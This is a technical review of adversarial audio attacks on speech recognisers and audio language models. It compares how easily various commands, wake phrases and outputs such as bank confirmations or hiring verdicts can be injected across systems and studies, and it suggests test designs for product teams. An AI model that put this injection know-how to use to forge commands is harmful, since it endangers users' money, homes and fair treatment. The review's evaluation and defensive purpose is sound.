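To test whether the same perturbation works on different people, the researchers made four perturbations for one male speaker, changing "stop" to "backward", "right" to "left", "yes" to "no" and "down" to "song". They added these to recordings of the same four words by 50 other men and 50 women. The targeted attack succeeded more than half the time for men and less than 40% of the time for women. The transcript was wrong, whether or not it was the target word, for 98% of the men's recordings and 74% of the women's. Changing the speaker therefore prevented the chosen output more often than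 it restored the correct one.

The carrier clearly matters even when the words stay the same. But all four perturbations were made for a man, so this does not show that women's speech is harder to attack. Perturbations made for a woman might show the opposite pattern. Yakura and Sakuma made a new perturbation for each clip, so their results compare the carriers more fairly.

Guo and colleagues also counted how many queries, or submissions of test audio, their search needed for four longer commands on four commercial services:

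| Spoken → target | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kitchen lights off" → "kitchen lights on" | 1,754 | 857 | 933 | 1,377 |
| "turn right" → "turn left" | 1,895 | 1,128 | 1,421 | 1,487 |
| "read my message" → "delete my message" | 2,342 | 1,520 | 1,436 | 1,781 |
| "call mom" → "call 911" | no result | 1,421 | 1,125 | no result |

The first three pairs come in the same order on all four services, which suggests that some changes are consistently harder to find. However, the number of queries measures the attacker's effort, not how loud the perturbation is. Each target appears with only one spoken command, so "call 911" may be difficult to reach in general, or only from "call mom". Trying to turn "call mom" into several targets, and several commands into "call 911", would distinguish these explanations.

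### An over-the-air test from 2026

Results from a newer recogniser would help check those from DeepSpeech. In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) attacked Wav2Vec2, a model from 2020, with a method similar to Yakura and Sakuma's. He simulated more than 700 rooms, then played each attack ten times through a portable loudspeaker to a laptop's microphone. The best version produced the exact target in 4 of 10 plays, and on average 9% of the words were wrong.

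Protopopov varied the settings of the attack, such as whether it simulated rooms and how strongly it hid the perturbation from human ears. He doesn't report comparing targets, and he names neither the target phrase nor the carrier, so the 40% can't be compared with the results for "hello world" or "ok google". A different phrase, or the same phrase in different music, might have done much better or worse with the same settings.

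## The same commands on different commercial recognisers

In most tests on commercial systems, phrases that were easy to inject on one recogniser were not consistently easy on others. If a phrase's own length, sounds or wording made it easy to inject, it should be easy on most recognisers. One attack made Alibaba's recogniser output "take a picture" in 71% of attempts, but Tencent's in only 4%. For "turn on the light", the same attack succeeded in 5% of attempts on Alibaba's and 59% on Tencent's. However, most of these tests used a single recording or perturbation for each command, so a low success rate may be due to a difficult phrase or just a poor piece of attack audio.

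### Six attacks and their scoring rules

CommanderSong (2018) and Devil's Whisper (2020) hide commands in songs. *Evaluating Fast Speech Based Adversarial Audio Attack* (Zhang, Yang and Fang, 2021) tests CommanderGabble, which uses fast, altered speech. *KenKu* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tests commands disguised as noise and commands hidden in songs. *CommanderUAP* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) creates one perturbation per command, meant to work when added to almost any speech. *EvilHarmony*, an undated project page, presents commands hidden in other audio, such as a recording of two people debating.

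The success rates are hard to compare because the studies counted different things.

| Attack | Attempts per command | What counted as success | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommanderSong, on the open-source toolkit Kaldi | up to 26 songs | share of the command's words transcribed correctly | published 2018 |
| Devil's Whisper, on voice assistants | 30 plays of one recording | the assistant acted on the command | tested October 2019 |
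| CommanderGabble, on transcription services | 11 playback speeds | the service recognised the command | presented 2021 |
| KenKu, on transcription services | as many versions as needed | exact match for at least one version | tested 2023 |
| KenKu, on phone assistants | up to 3 plays | exact match at least once | tested 2023 |
| CommanderUAP, on transcription services | 100 speech recordings | the command appeared somewhere in the transcript | published 2024 |
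| EvilHarmony, on Alibaba's service | one example | transcripts shown without a score | undated |

The score for the ten English examples from *EvilHarmony* depends heavily on the matching rule. Five of Alibaba's transcripts match the apparent target exactly, such as "Where is my car." Four more contain the target with extra words, such as "Take a picture of me." The last reads "To make it a warmer." The score would be 50% under exact match and 90% under the rule that Sun and colleagues used, and an assistant might act on all ten. The examples are demonstrations, so none of these figures is an estimate of how often the attack works.

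CommanderSong's rule causes a different problem. On one transcription service from the Chinese company iFLYTEK, "airplane mode on" scored 66%, while "open the door" and "good night" scored 100%. If CommanderSong used the same rule there, 66% could mean that the service recognised two of the three words, in which case the attack never produced the whole command. On iFLYTEK's voice keyboard, "airplane mode on" scored 0% and the other two again scored 100%.

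### Results by command and system

The table shows commands tested on at least two commercial systems. The first four columns come from Devil's Whisper and the last four from Sun and colleagues. Percentages from the two sources are not directly comparable. A dash means that combination was not tested.

| Command | Google Assistant | Google Home | Microsoft Cortana | Amazon Echo | iFLYTEK | Baidu | Tencent | Alibaba |
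|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| call 911 | 63% | 83% | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| turn on airplane mode | 63% | 60% | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| navigate to my home | 60% | 87% | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| turn off the light | 53% | 50% | – | 93% | – | – | – | – |
| turn on the Bluetooth | 50% | 70% | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| turn on the WiFi | 40% | 20% | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| play music | 27% | 93% | – | 70% | – | – | – | – |
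| take a picture | 17% | 80% | – | – | 79% | 44% | 4% | 71% |
| open YouTube | 13% | 73% | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| set an alarm on 8 am | 13% | no working audio | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| what is the weather | – | – | 50% | 100% | – | – | – | – |
| turn off the computer | – | – | 23% | 37% | – | – | – | – |
| where is my car | – | – | – | 77% | 50% | 34% | 3% | 29% |
| turn on the light | – | – | – | – | 66% | 70% | 59% | 5% |
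| open the front door | – | – | – | – | 68% | 45% | 0% | 4% |
| good night | – | – | – | – | 70% | 50% | 0% | 14% |

Google Assistant and Google Home are the best pair to compare, because the researchers tried the same ten commands on both. The rank correlation between the two sets of results (1 if the commands fall in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed) is 0.2, which is close to no relation. But with only ten commands, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.75, so the true agreement could be fairly strong.

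For five of the ten commands, the SNR is the same on both systems to a hundredth of a decibel, so the researchers probably played the same recordings. One of these commands, "Play music", worked in 27% of plays on the Assistant and 93% on Google Home. A bad recording can't explain that difference. The recognisers may explain it, but the microphones, loudspeakers and playback devices also differed.

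Results also differed between two Amazon systems. The attack produced working audio for four of ten commands on Amazon Transcribe, an online transcription service, but for all ten on the Echo. On the Echo, the four commands that had worked on Transcribe succeeded in 54% of plays, and the six that had failed succeeded in 62%. "What is the weather" failed on Transcribe but worked every time on the Echo. Transcribe also misrecognised some of the commands in plain synthetic speech, especially the wake word "Echo", so some of these failures may have had little to do with the command itself.

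The results from Sun and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much the success rate depends on the command. Differences between the four services account for more than half of the variation in the 20 success rates, measured by squared deviations from the mean. Differences between the five commands account for only about an eighth. The remaining third comes from particular combinations of service and command, such as "take a picture" on Alibaba's service. Chance explains very little of that third, because each rate is based on 100 recordings.

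### Difficult phrases or poor recordings

For each command, those 100 recordings all carried the same perturbation. They show reliably that Tencent's recogniser resists this perturbation for "take a picture", but a different perturbation for the same phrase might succeed much more often. Tencent's service also often returned "null" for noisy audio, so some low scores may be unrelated to the wording of the command.

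Devil's Whisper also tried to hide four commands in 100 pop songs each, feeding the files directly to online speech recognition services. On Microsoft's service, "what is the weather" worked in 59 songs and "make it warmer" in 56. On Google's, "turn off the light" worked in 58 and "navigate to my home" in 60. With 100 songs per command, chance could easily produce differences this small.

The four commands therefore look about equally easy when the result doesn't depend on a single song. All four had already worked in earlier tests, so a harder one might have stood out if it had been included. Still, much of the spread in the table could come from individual recordings and the playback equipment.

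There is also some evidence that command rankings carry over between recognisers. Google's online service offers several recognisers, and the attack produced working audio for all ten commands on two of them. Since every command succeeded on both, the commands have to be ranked by SNR rather than success rate. The rank correlation between the two recognisers' SNRs is 0.7, so commands that needed a loud perturbation on one usually needed one on the other. "Turn on the WiFi" and "turn on the Bluetooth" were among the three commands that needed the loudest perturbations on both.

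This could come from a shared weakness in Google's recognisers or from the attack. The open-source recognisers that the researchers used to prepare the audio had no entries for "WiFi", "Bluetooth" or "YouTube". A word may look hard to inject on every recogniser only because the attacker's tools handle it badly. The query counts from Guo and colleagues also followed the same order on four commercial services, but they covered only three changes of wording.

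There is too little published data to tell whether a phrase that is easy to inject into one commercial recogniser is generally easy to inject into others. The data show more clearly that the same attack audio or perturbation can work well on one system and fail on another.

### What an average of 64.6% conceals

Sun and colleagues also ran a white-box attack on Kaldi. The average success rate over ten commands was 64.6%. A transcript counted as a success if it began with the target command and continued only with irrelevant labels such as "[noise]". They then played 25 recordings per command over the air, five times each. A recording counted as a success if Kaldi output the command at least twice.

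| Command | Audio file | Over the air |
|---|---|---|
| take a picture | 84% | 80% |
| shut down now | 71% | 56% |
| make a credit card payment | 69% | 64% |
| where is my car | 69% | 56% |
| turn off the light | 63% | 36% |
| airplane mode on | 62% | 60% |
| open the front door | 59% | 56% |
| turn on GPS | 58% | 28% |
| lock phone | 56% | 40% |
| read mail | 55% | 32% |
| **Average** | **64.6%** | **50.8%** |

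For audio files, the best command is 29 percentage points above the worst. Over the air, the gap grows to 52 points. The average there is 50.8%, but six commands are above 55% and the other four are at 40% or lower. A designer who used the average to judge the risk to "turn on GPS" would overestimate it by 23 points, at least for this attack.

"Take a picture" may lead partly because the researchers used it to compare settings for the attack, then adopted the setting that gave 84%. Without this command, the average for audio files falls to 62.4%, and the other nine commands score between 55% and 71%.

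In the version made for commercial services, "take a picture" no longer led, scoring 27% on Kaldi compared with 36% for "open the front door". The recogniser and the phrases were the same in both versions, so the change must come from the attack, the more lenient scoring rule or chance.

The order of the commands was fairly stable between the file and loudspeaker tests, with a rank correlation of 0.73. This is higher than the correlation between Google Assistant and Google Home, but the file and loudspeaker tests used the same recogniser and the same perturbations.

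### Medium-length commands did best

"Read mail" and "lock phone", which have two words each, had the two lowest scores for audio files. "Make a credit card payment" has five words and scored higher than both. Shorter commands were therefore not always easier to inject.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of command length with many more commands. They chose 100 popular commands at random, of which 27 had one word ("Louder"), 26 had two or three ("Turn up volume"), and 47 had four or more ("Where is my stuff?"). The two- or three-word commands had the highest success rate, at 95%. Ordinary commands that were just sped up had a success rate of 28%.

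A single word lacks context, as in the Alexa test, and a long command has more words that can be misrecognised, so two or three words might be a good compromise. This is only one explanation, and the middle group's lead may be small, since the services recognised most of the attack audio. If each command counts once, a rate of 95% over 26 commands has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 99%.

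Devil's Whisper gives similarly mixed results for ordinary sentences on IBM's recogniser. The longest, "A partnership is a business owned by two or more people", worked in 2 of 30 plays. But the five-word "Education is provided by schools" worked in only 4, while the eight-word "Children are divided by age groups into grades" worked in 18.

### How researchers chose the commands

Most of the lists contain about ten short, common commands. CommanderSong uses 12 that it describes as "commonly used ones", and Devil's Whisper uses ten frequent commands for each assistant. Wu and colleagues reused ten from earlier work to compare attacks fairly. *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2025) also follows earlier papers in using ten common commands, but on four research recognisers.

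Reusing a list makes attacks comparable, but it also means that ten successes in each of several papers may all come from the same few phrases. These phrases are probably easier than average because they contain words that most recognisers know. Sun and colleagues also checked that Kaldi correctly transcribed ordinary speech for each of their ten commands before they began. Attacks might succeed much less often with a command that contains an unusual name or a long number.

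The recordings can be selected too. For most assistants, Devil's Whisper played only recordings that had already fooled the matching online service with high confidence. Its headline result is that 98% of commands worked on assistants, but it counts a command as successful if at least one recording worked. Many of those recordings failed most of the times they were played. There is no sign that failures were hidden, and the paper lists the alarm command that never worked on Google Home.

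A larger test by Wu and colleagues gives an idea of how much better an attack can look when it is tested on only a few commands. They first tuned their attack on ten commands, then ran it with fixed settings on 60.

| Attack and setting | Ten commands | 60 commands |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-like, online services | 100% | 94.0% |
| Hidden in songs, online services | 100% | 98.7% |
| Noise-like, phone assistants at 10 cm | 100% | 71.1% |
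| Hidden in songs, phone assistants at 10 cm | 60% | 55.6% |
| Noise-like, phone assistants at 1 m | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| Hidden in songs, phone assistants at 1 m | 16.7% | 13.3% |

Every average fell, by as much as 29 points. The researchers attribute the lower rates on phones to the fixed settings, which they had tuned for the original ten commands. The new commands may also have been harder, and the test can't separate the two explanations. The average for a short, tuned list therefore overstates the risk for an arbitrary command, unless the attacker tunes the attack for that command. The 60 were common voice commands, so the rate for rarer ones could be lower still.

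This test could have shown whether the same phrases are difficult everywhere, but the paper reports only totals. The noise-like attack failed for 4 of the 60 commands on Google's service and 6 on Alibaba's. If the failures were unrelated, the chance of two or more commands failing on both services would be less than one in twenty, so a list of the failed commands would have been good evidence even with so few failures.

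### Attack audio that stopped working

Providers update their recognisers without announcing every change, so old rankings may no longer hold. In January 2019, Siri accepted recordings of seven commands from the Devil's Whisper project, including "call 911" and "turn on airplane mode". Since July 2019, the recordings have not worked. The researchers also tried eight clips that simply mixed synthetic speech with a song, and only one worked. They suspect that Apple made Siri ignore speech with music behind it. Such a change would affect every command hidden in a song, whatever its words.

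Updates can also affect some recordings but not others. *ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains this using the decision boundary, the line between sounds a model transcribes one way and sounds it transcribes another. Training on new data moves this line. Attack audio often lies close to it, so a small shift can put the audio back on the harmless side. Ordinary speech is probably further from the line, so an update could stop an attack without noticeably changing how accurately the recogniser transcribes its users' speech.

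An update that blocks old attack recordings may not block new ones made with the same method. When Wu and colleagues repeated Devil's Whisper in 2023 with new audio, it still worked for nine of ten commands on both Google's and Microsoft's services, but for only four on Alibaba's, six on iFLYTEK's and seven on Tencent's. On phones, it did worse than in the original study, which the researchers think could be due to countermeasures or to different loudspeakers and microphones. Cheng and colleagues report that their attack, which alters speech differently, continued to work after updates.

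Rankings can change within months. Devil's Whisper tested two commands on each of four assistants, playing each command ten times in July 2019 and 30 times in October. Judging by the SNRs, at least six of the eight recordings appear to have been the same in both tests.

| Assistant | Command | July 2019 | October 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | take a picture | 50% | 17% |
| Google Assistant | navigate to my home | 40% | 60% |
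| Google Home | turn off the light | 70% | 50% |
| Google Home | play music | 30% | 93% |
| Microsoft Cortana | make it warmer | 90% | 60% |
| Microsoft Cortana | open the website | 80% | 97% |
| Amazon Echo | turn off the computer | 70% | 37% |
| Amazon Echo | call my wife | 30% | 57% |

On all four assistants, the command that did better in July did worse in October. The rise for "play music" on Google Home is far too large to be chance, but it may have come from changes in equipment as well as from updates. In October, the researchers used a different loudspeaker for Google Home and played the audio from a phone instead of a laptop. In CommanderSong's tests on Kaldi, changing the loudspeaker alone reversed the order of two commands. A command to call a string of emergency numbers scored 96% and a credit card command 90% through a portable loudspeaker, but 60% and 82% through a laptop.

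The Echo is the best test of an update because the researchers list the same laptop, loudspeaker and Echo model on both dates. Its two commands also swapped rank, but each was played only ten times in July, so neither change is large enough to rule out chance.

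## Audio language models: wake phrases, commands and long targets

Some newer voice assistants replace the separate recogniser with an audio language model, which takes in sound and text together and can answer questions or operate other software. Researchers have compared only a few target phrases on these models. In the clearest comparison, from December 2025, the wake phrase "Hey Qwen" was harder to inject than two longer phrases. In the tests with garbled and ultrasonic commands, by contrast, the wake phrase usually did best.

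### From sound to vectors to text

DeepSpeech assigns a letter, a space or a blank to each frame of a recording. In an audio language model, an encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers that describe the sound at each moment). A language model then takes these vectors, along with any text instructions, and generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to connect the audio encoder to the language model. Some models convert the sound into discrete audio tokens that the language model treats as extra vocabulary. Others use a small network called an adapter to turn the encoder's vectors into vectors like those the language model uses for words. A third design combines both methods.

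The length of an audio language model's output doesn't depend on the number of audio frames. DeepSpeech can output at most 50 characters per second of audio, while an audio language model could produce a whole paragraph in response to a short sound. Its output can also be a reply or an instruction to another program instead of a transcript, so an attacker's target phrase might be something the assistant says, such as "I will delete your data", rather than a user's command.

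### How expectations could change the cost

As with Whisper, the probability of each token depends on the audio and the text so far, but now it also depends on the instructions. Bayes' rule separates the influence of the sound from that of the model's expectations. If X is the audio, s the instructions, y the target phrase and z the output the model would otherwise give, then

p(y | X, s) / p(z | X, s) = [p(X | y, s) / p(X | z, s)] × [p(y | s) / p(z | s)]

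The last factor compares how likely the two outputs are before the model receives any sound. If the instructions make z a thousand times as likely as y, the altered audio has to fit y more than a thousand times better than it fits z for y to become the more likely output. A real model does not calculate these factors separately, so the equation only indicates which targets should be easier.

A target that fits the instructions should need a smaller perturbation than one that contradicts them. Predictable words, such as "mode" after "turn on airplane", should add little to the perturbation. A four-digit PIN should need a large perturbation for its length, because no digit is more likely than another and the audio has to determine all four. Each extra character added about 0.1 dB on DeepSpeech, but on an audio language model the increase from an extra word should depend much more on the word.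 No one seems to have measured this.

Some evidence suggests that instructions compete with the sound for the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of its input). Chen and colleagues wanted attack audio that would work whatever the user asked, but found that the user's input draws attention away from the audio. They therefore prepared the audio with many different requests and pushed the model's attention towards it. Average success rates with new requests were between 79% and 96% on 13 models. This supports the idea that s affects how hard an attack is, but does not show which phrases are harder.

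### Three targets, all at 100%

*Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, July 2025) compared a wake phrase with two longer commands, and all three succeeded every time. The researchers had white-box access to Qwen2-Audio, an open audio language model. Their targets were "Hey Qwen", "Hey Qwen, delete my calendar events" and "Hey Qwen, send money to X". The noises lasted two or four seconds, with peaks limited to 1% or 10% of the maximum amplitude. They generated ten outputs for each of the 12 combinations of target, duration and peak limit, and every output matched the target exactly.

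This is another ceiling effect, because even the shortest, quietest noise worked for all three targets. Finding a difference between them would require a stricter limit on the noise. The test was also easy because the researchers gave the model no text instructions and did not add the noise to any speech, so little else in the input could steer the model toward a different output.

### One perturbation for a thousand recordings

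Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, tested the same model under harder conditions. They made a single perturbation for each of three targets, "Hey Qwen", "Unlock the door" and "I will delete your data", and added it to recordings they had not used to make it.

To make a perturbation, they synthesised speech of the target phrase and ran it through Qwen2-Audio's encoder, which comes from Whisper. They then added the perturbation to audiobook recordings and adjusted it until the encoder's vectors for those recordings resembled the vectors for the synthetic phrase, frame by frame. They limited the perturbation's peak to 2% of the maximum amplitude. They did not use the language model until the final test.

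The group tested each perturbation on 1,000 recordings from each of three collections. MInDS-14 contains telephone-style speech in American, British and Australian English. LibriSpeech test-other is a difficult set of audiobook readings, and Speech Commands contains one-second clips of single keywords.

| Recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MInDS-14 | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
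| LibriSpeech test-other | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| Speech Commands | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% |
| **Average** | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

Random noise with the same peak limit never produced any of the targets.

The scores are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used a looser matching rule for the wake phrase. They accepted common spellings such as "quinn" and "quin" for "Qwen", but required the other two targets to match exactly, apart from capital letters and punctuation. The looser rule can only have raised the score for "Hey Qwen", so it does not explain why this phrase scored lowest. Some of its failures may still be spelling problems, if the model wrote a variant the researchers did not accept.

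Chance variation between recordings does not explain the gap either. With 1,000 recordings, the 95% interval for the lowest score, 61.0%, runs from about 58% to 64%. But all 1,000 recordings had the same perturbation, as in the tests by Sun and colleagues on commercial services. "Hey Qwen" may be a hard phrase, or this perturbation may be a poor one. Testing several perturbations per phrase, each made from a different synthetic voice, would help distinguish these explanations.

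Ziv and colleagues suggest that the wake phrase is sensitive to the short length and limited range of sounds of the Speech Commands clips. The short length is not a convincing explanation, because "I will delete your data" takes longer to say and had its best result on those clips. The wake phrase also trailed the other targets by 10 to 20 percentage points on the two other collections.

The language model's bias towards common words may be a better explanation. "Qwen" is an unusual name, so the model may output a more common word even when the encoder's vectors resemble those for "Hey Qwen". The attack could not correct for this because it optimised only the encoder's output. Yakura and Sakuma gave a similar explanation for their difficulty with "ok google" on DeepSpeech, where the attack also left out the language model. Both explanations are conjectures. An attack optimised through the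 whole model could test this, but Ziv and colleagues used theirs only to compare speed and memory use. Replacing "Qwen" with a common name of similar length would be another test.

There was also no dedicated detector for the wake phrase, so Qwen2-Audio had to write "Hey Qwen" as ordinary text. A detector probably made the wake phrase easier to inject in the older experiments, so this result is no reason to think that a phone's wake phrase is hard to inject.

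Which of the other two targets ranked higher depended on the carrier, as it did for two of the phrases that Yakura and Sakuma hid in music. "Unlock the door" was more than 5 points ahead of "I will delete your data" on both collections of longer speech, but 8 points behind on the one-second clips. This reversal isn't visible in their averages, which differ by only 1.1 points.

### Bank details, hiring verdicts and music labels

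In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) tested more varied targets, including some that conflict with the model's instructions. They designed their attack to survive audio compression, which messaging apps and internet calls use to send less data. The table shows success rates without compression, at the middle of the three perturbation limits they tried. An attempt counted as a success if the target appeared word for word anywhere in the output. The SNR is an average over the three models.

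| Carrier | Target | SNR | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English banking request | PIN, transfer confirmation or similar | 6.1 dB | 88% | 82% | 44% |
| English job interview | favourable hiring verdict | 7.3 dB | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| Mandarin job interview | favourable hiring verdict | not given | 29% | 21% | 21% |
| Music | "human-produced" label | 3.9 dB | 97.5% | 95% | 97.5% |
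| Music | "no copyright match" label | 0.0 dB | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Roh and colleagues consider the banking targets the hardest because one wrong character in a PIN or policy statement makes the attempt fail. They place the hiring verdict in the middle because the model's instructions compete with it. All the candidates were underqualified, so an honest assessment would have favoured a different verdict. The music labels are short and were the easiest.

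This order fits the idea that expectations matter, but the comparison can't isolate their effect because the attacks also differed in other ways. The easiest targets had music as their carrier, while the others had speech. The music attacks were also louder relative to the carrier, at 0 dB, which gave the perturbation about four times the relative power it had in the banking attacks. Complexity also doesn't explain why Audio Flamingo 3 did no better on the hiring verdict than on the banking targets.

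The clearest result in the table is that changing the carrier interviews from English to Mandarin, with the same kind of verdict as the target, lowered the success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni from 84% to 21%. The researchers suggest that the attack works better when the carrier is in the same language as the instructions. An experimenter could isolate the effect of expectations by keeping the recordings and the target fixed and changing only the instructions.

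### How long a target can be

Roh and colleagues also varied the target's length from 2 to 32 words on Qwen2-Audio. They kept the music carriers at 25 seconds and compressed the resulting audio with Opus, a common format for calls and voice messages. Its bitrate, in kilobits per second (kbps), is the amount of data it keeps for each second of audio.

With targets of up to eight words, the attack worked on every carrier at bitrates of 24 kbps and above. Success declined at 15 to 20 words and fell sharply at 32. At 16 kbps, the attack began to fail on shorter targets than it did at higher bitrates. The researchers therefore suspect that compression was the more immediate cause of failure for targets below 20 words.

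The sweep used only three carriers. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 44%, and zero out of three with a true rate as high as 56%. Testing at several bitrates adds little, since the three attacks are the same each time. The sweep is reasonable evidence that very long targets are harder on this model, but it cannot show where between 8 and 32 words the limit lies.

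The loss, which measures how far the model is from producing the target, also suggests that the collapse involves more than the extra chances for an error. It rose about fivefold at 32 words, from 0.011 to 0.052. If this is the usual average per token, individual tokens also became harder to force. The probability of producing a whole target of n tokens would then be roughly e^(−n × loss), which for 32 tokens is about 70% at the lower loss and 19% at the higher one.

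The attack may have run out of optimisation steps, since the standard procedure stopped after 1,000. Lack of space in the audio is an unlikely cause, because 32 English words have roughly 180 characters and even DeepSpeech could output 1,250 from 25 seconds of audio. Running the attack for longer on the 32-word targets would show whether the model or the attack sets the limit.

### When the attacked speech is long

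An untargeted attack has no target phrase, so the relevant length is that of the speech being attacked. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, disrupted the transcription of live speech. Their system records the start of a sentence, uses a language model to predict the next words, and makes a three-second perturbation based on that prediction. At an SNR of 20 dB, it raised the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0, which, like DeepSpeech, uses CTC, from 2% to as much as 35.6%.

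The attack succeeded less often on longer recordings. In one LibriSpeech test, Xie and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised the word error rate by at least 10 percentage points. It succeeded on 91.2% of recordings with 6 to 15 words and 74.9% of those with 16 or more. They suggest that a longer sentence gives the recogniser more context to recover from the damage. But part of the difference comes from the threshold itself, because one extra error is enough to reach it in a ten-word sentence, while a thirty-word sentence needs three. The perturbation also covers a smaller share of a longer recording.

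The same study provides weak evidence that word context can protect a transcript. Perturbations made for wav2vec 2.0 raised the word error rate of HuBERT, a similar recogniser, from about 2% to as much as 19%. On a small version of Whisper, the error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. Xie and colleagues think Whisper's decoder may use the surrounding words to override damaged sound, but Whisper also processes the audio differently from the start, and they did not test these causes separately. They also did not design any of the perturbations for Whisper, so an attack made for it might work much better.

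## How to measure sensitivity command by command

Most experiments so far used only one recording or perturbation per phrase, and the phrases differed in several ways at once. A difference in results between two phrases could therefore come from the audio, the length, the sounds or the words. A product team that owns or hosts a recogniser can separate these causes, because it can run thousands of trials, keep the software version fixed and read every transcript. It could measure each command's recognition threshold and how hard it is to inject, then test whether one predicts the other.

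### Commands that differ in one respect at a time

Word length, frequency and the number of similar-sounding alternatives are closely linked in ordinary English. Longer words are usually rarer and have fewer neighbours, which are words that differ from them by one phoneme. Goldwater and colleagues measured these links in telephone speech with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Tau was −0.48 between a word's length in phonemes and its frequency, and −0.61 between its length and its number of neighbours.

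These links partly hid the effect of length on errors. Length made only a small difference by itself, but a larger one once the researchers controlled for frequency and for how long each word took to say.

A team that tests only its most popular commands will have the same problem. It could instead fill a grid, as in this invented example for a home assistant that also handles payments. The numbers are ARPAbet phoneme counts.

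| Length and consequence | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Short, harmless | "play music" (9) | "play zydeco" (9) |
| Short, harmful if forged | "send money" (8) | "unlatch gate" (8) |
| Long, harmless | "turn on the light in the kitchen" (19) | "dim the sconce in the larder" (19) |
| Long, harmful if forged | "send all my money to my brother" (21) | "wire the escrow to my creditor" (21) |

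The two commands in each row have the same number of phonemes, so a difference between them can't come from phoneme count. It could still come from the particular sounds, so each cell needs several commands. If the team also contrasts commands full of vowels with commands full of stops and fricatives, there are 16 combinations, which makes 48 commands at three per combination.

The grid should vary consequence separately, even though a recogniser has no information about what a command will do. Harmful commands may contain more names and numbers or be longer, so they should be compared with harmless commands that match them in these respects. Otherwise, the team could not tell whether payment commands are easy to forge because of their wording or because of something else in the product, such as a list of expected phrases.

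### Frequency and neighbours in research on human listeners

Psychologists have studied for decades why people mishear some words more than others, and they have standard ways to account for word frequency and similar-sounding neighbours. *Universal Features in Phonological Neighbor Networks* describes a broad consensus that a sound activates many words in a listener's memory, each according to its frequency and its similarity to the sound, and that these words then compete.

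Researchers therefore often sort their test words by both properties. *Visual Inhibition Measures Predict Speech-in-Noise Perception* describes common words with few neighbours as "lexically easy" and rare words with many neighbours as "lexically hard". Other studies combine the two in one number, the frequency-weighted neighbourhood density, which is the sum of the frequencies of a word's neighbours. A word with three common neighbours can score higher than one with five rare neighbours.

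In a full sentence, the relevant frequency is that of the word in its context. *Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (Meylan, Nair and Griffiths, 2021) gives a made-up example in which someone hears "I bought a bear" or "I bought a pear" at the farmers' market. The sound fits "bear" perfectly (1.0) and "pear" slightly less well (0.8), but "pear" is far more likely in that sentence (0.9 against 0.1). Multiplying the two values for each word gives 0.1 for "bear" and 0.72 for "pear", so the listener should choose "pear" with probability 0.72 / 0.82, or 88%. "Bear" is the more frequent word in many text collections, so a model using only word counts would often get this wrong.

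The team should therefore score each command with a language model and count how often its words occur. In the telephone data, a word's probability given the two words before it predicted errors better than its overall frequency did, although both had an effect.

Neighbour counts may be less useful for commands than for single words. Much of the research on people uses isolated words. Goldwater and colleagues instead studied words in conversation and found the most errors on words with a moderate number of neighbours, a pattern they could not explain. Many of the worst words belonged to doubly confusable pairs, such as "asked" and "ask". For each command, the team should therefore list the closest phrase that the product would also accept, along with its language-model score.

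More recent evidence also suggests that context reduces the problem. Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, ran wav2vec 2.0 on interviews from Washington, DC, and looked at words prone to certain shortened pronunciations. Of the errors on these words, 7.9% were neighbours of the correct word. Adding a separate language model reduced that share to 3.3% and the total number of errors by about a third. But the language model's training text included transcripts of the same interviews, so the benefit would probably be smaller on new speech.

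*The Presence of Background Noise Extends the Competitor Space* concludes from a computer simulation that noise may bring in more competitors for human listeners. If recognisers behave similarly, a count of words one phoneme away will miss some of the alternatives that matter at low SNRs. How far the similarity goes is an open question. In *The Psychometrics of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Weerts, Rosen and colleagues (2021) ran standard listening experiments on several recognisers and found that none was a good stand-in for a human listener. The team can borrow the methods of this research, but words that people find hard may not be hard for its recogniser.

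### The same speakers, noise and carriers for every command

In a crossed design, every speaker says every command, and every command goes through the same noise samples. If one group of people recorded "send money" and another recorded "unlatch gate", a difference between the speakers could look like a difference between the commands. This risk is serious because speaker identity was the most important single factor in both recognisers that Goldwater and colleagues analysed.

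The speakers should also have the same accents as the product's users. Speakers of African American English, for example, often drop the last consonant of a word like "cold" or say "-in" for "-ing". In the data from Mojarad and Tang, these pronunciations raised the word error rate by about 2 to 4 percentage points. A command containing such words could therefore be recognized less accurately for some groups of users than for others.

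Someone should check the recordings for misread commands without seeing the recogniser's transcripts. Otherwise the checker may reject recordings because the recogniser failed on them, which would make difficult commands look easier than they are.

The team then has to bring all the recordings to the same level before adding noise. It should measure that level over the speech alone, because pauses lower a recording's average power. If pauses were included, a command with a long pause would end up with louder speech at the same nominal SNR and would appear more robust. *French Version of the Antiphasic Digits-in-Noise Test for Smartphone Hearing Screening* (Ceccato, Duran and colleagues, 2021) measured the level over speech alone when setting its noise to match spoken digits.

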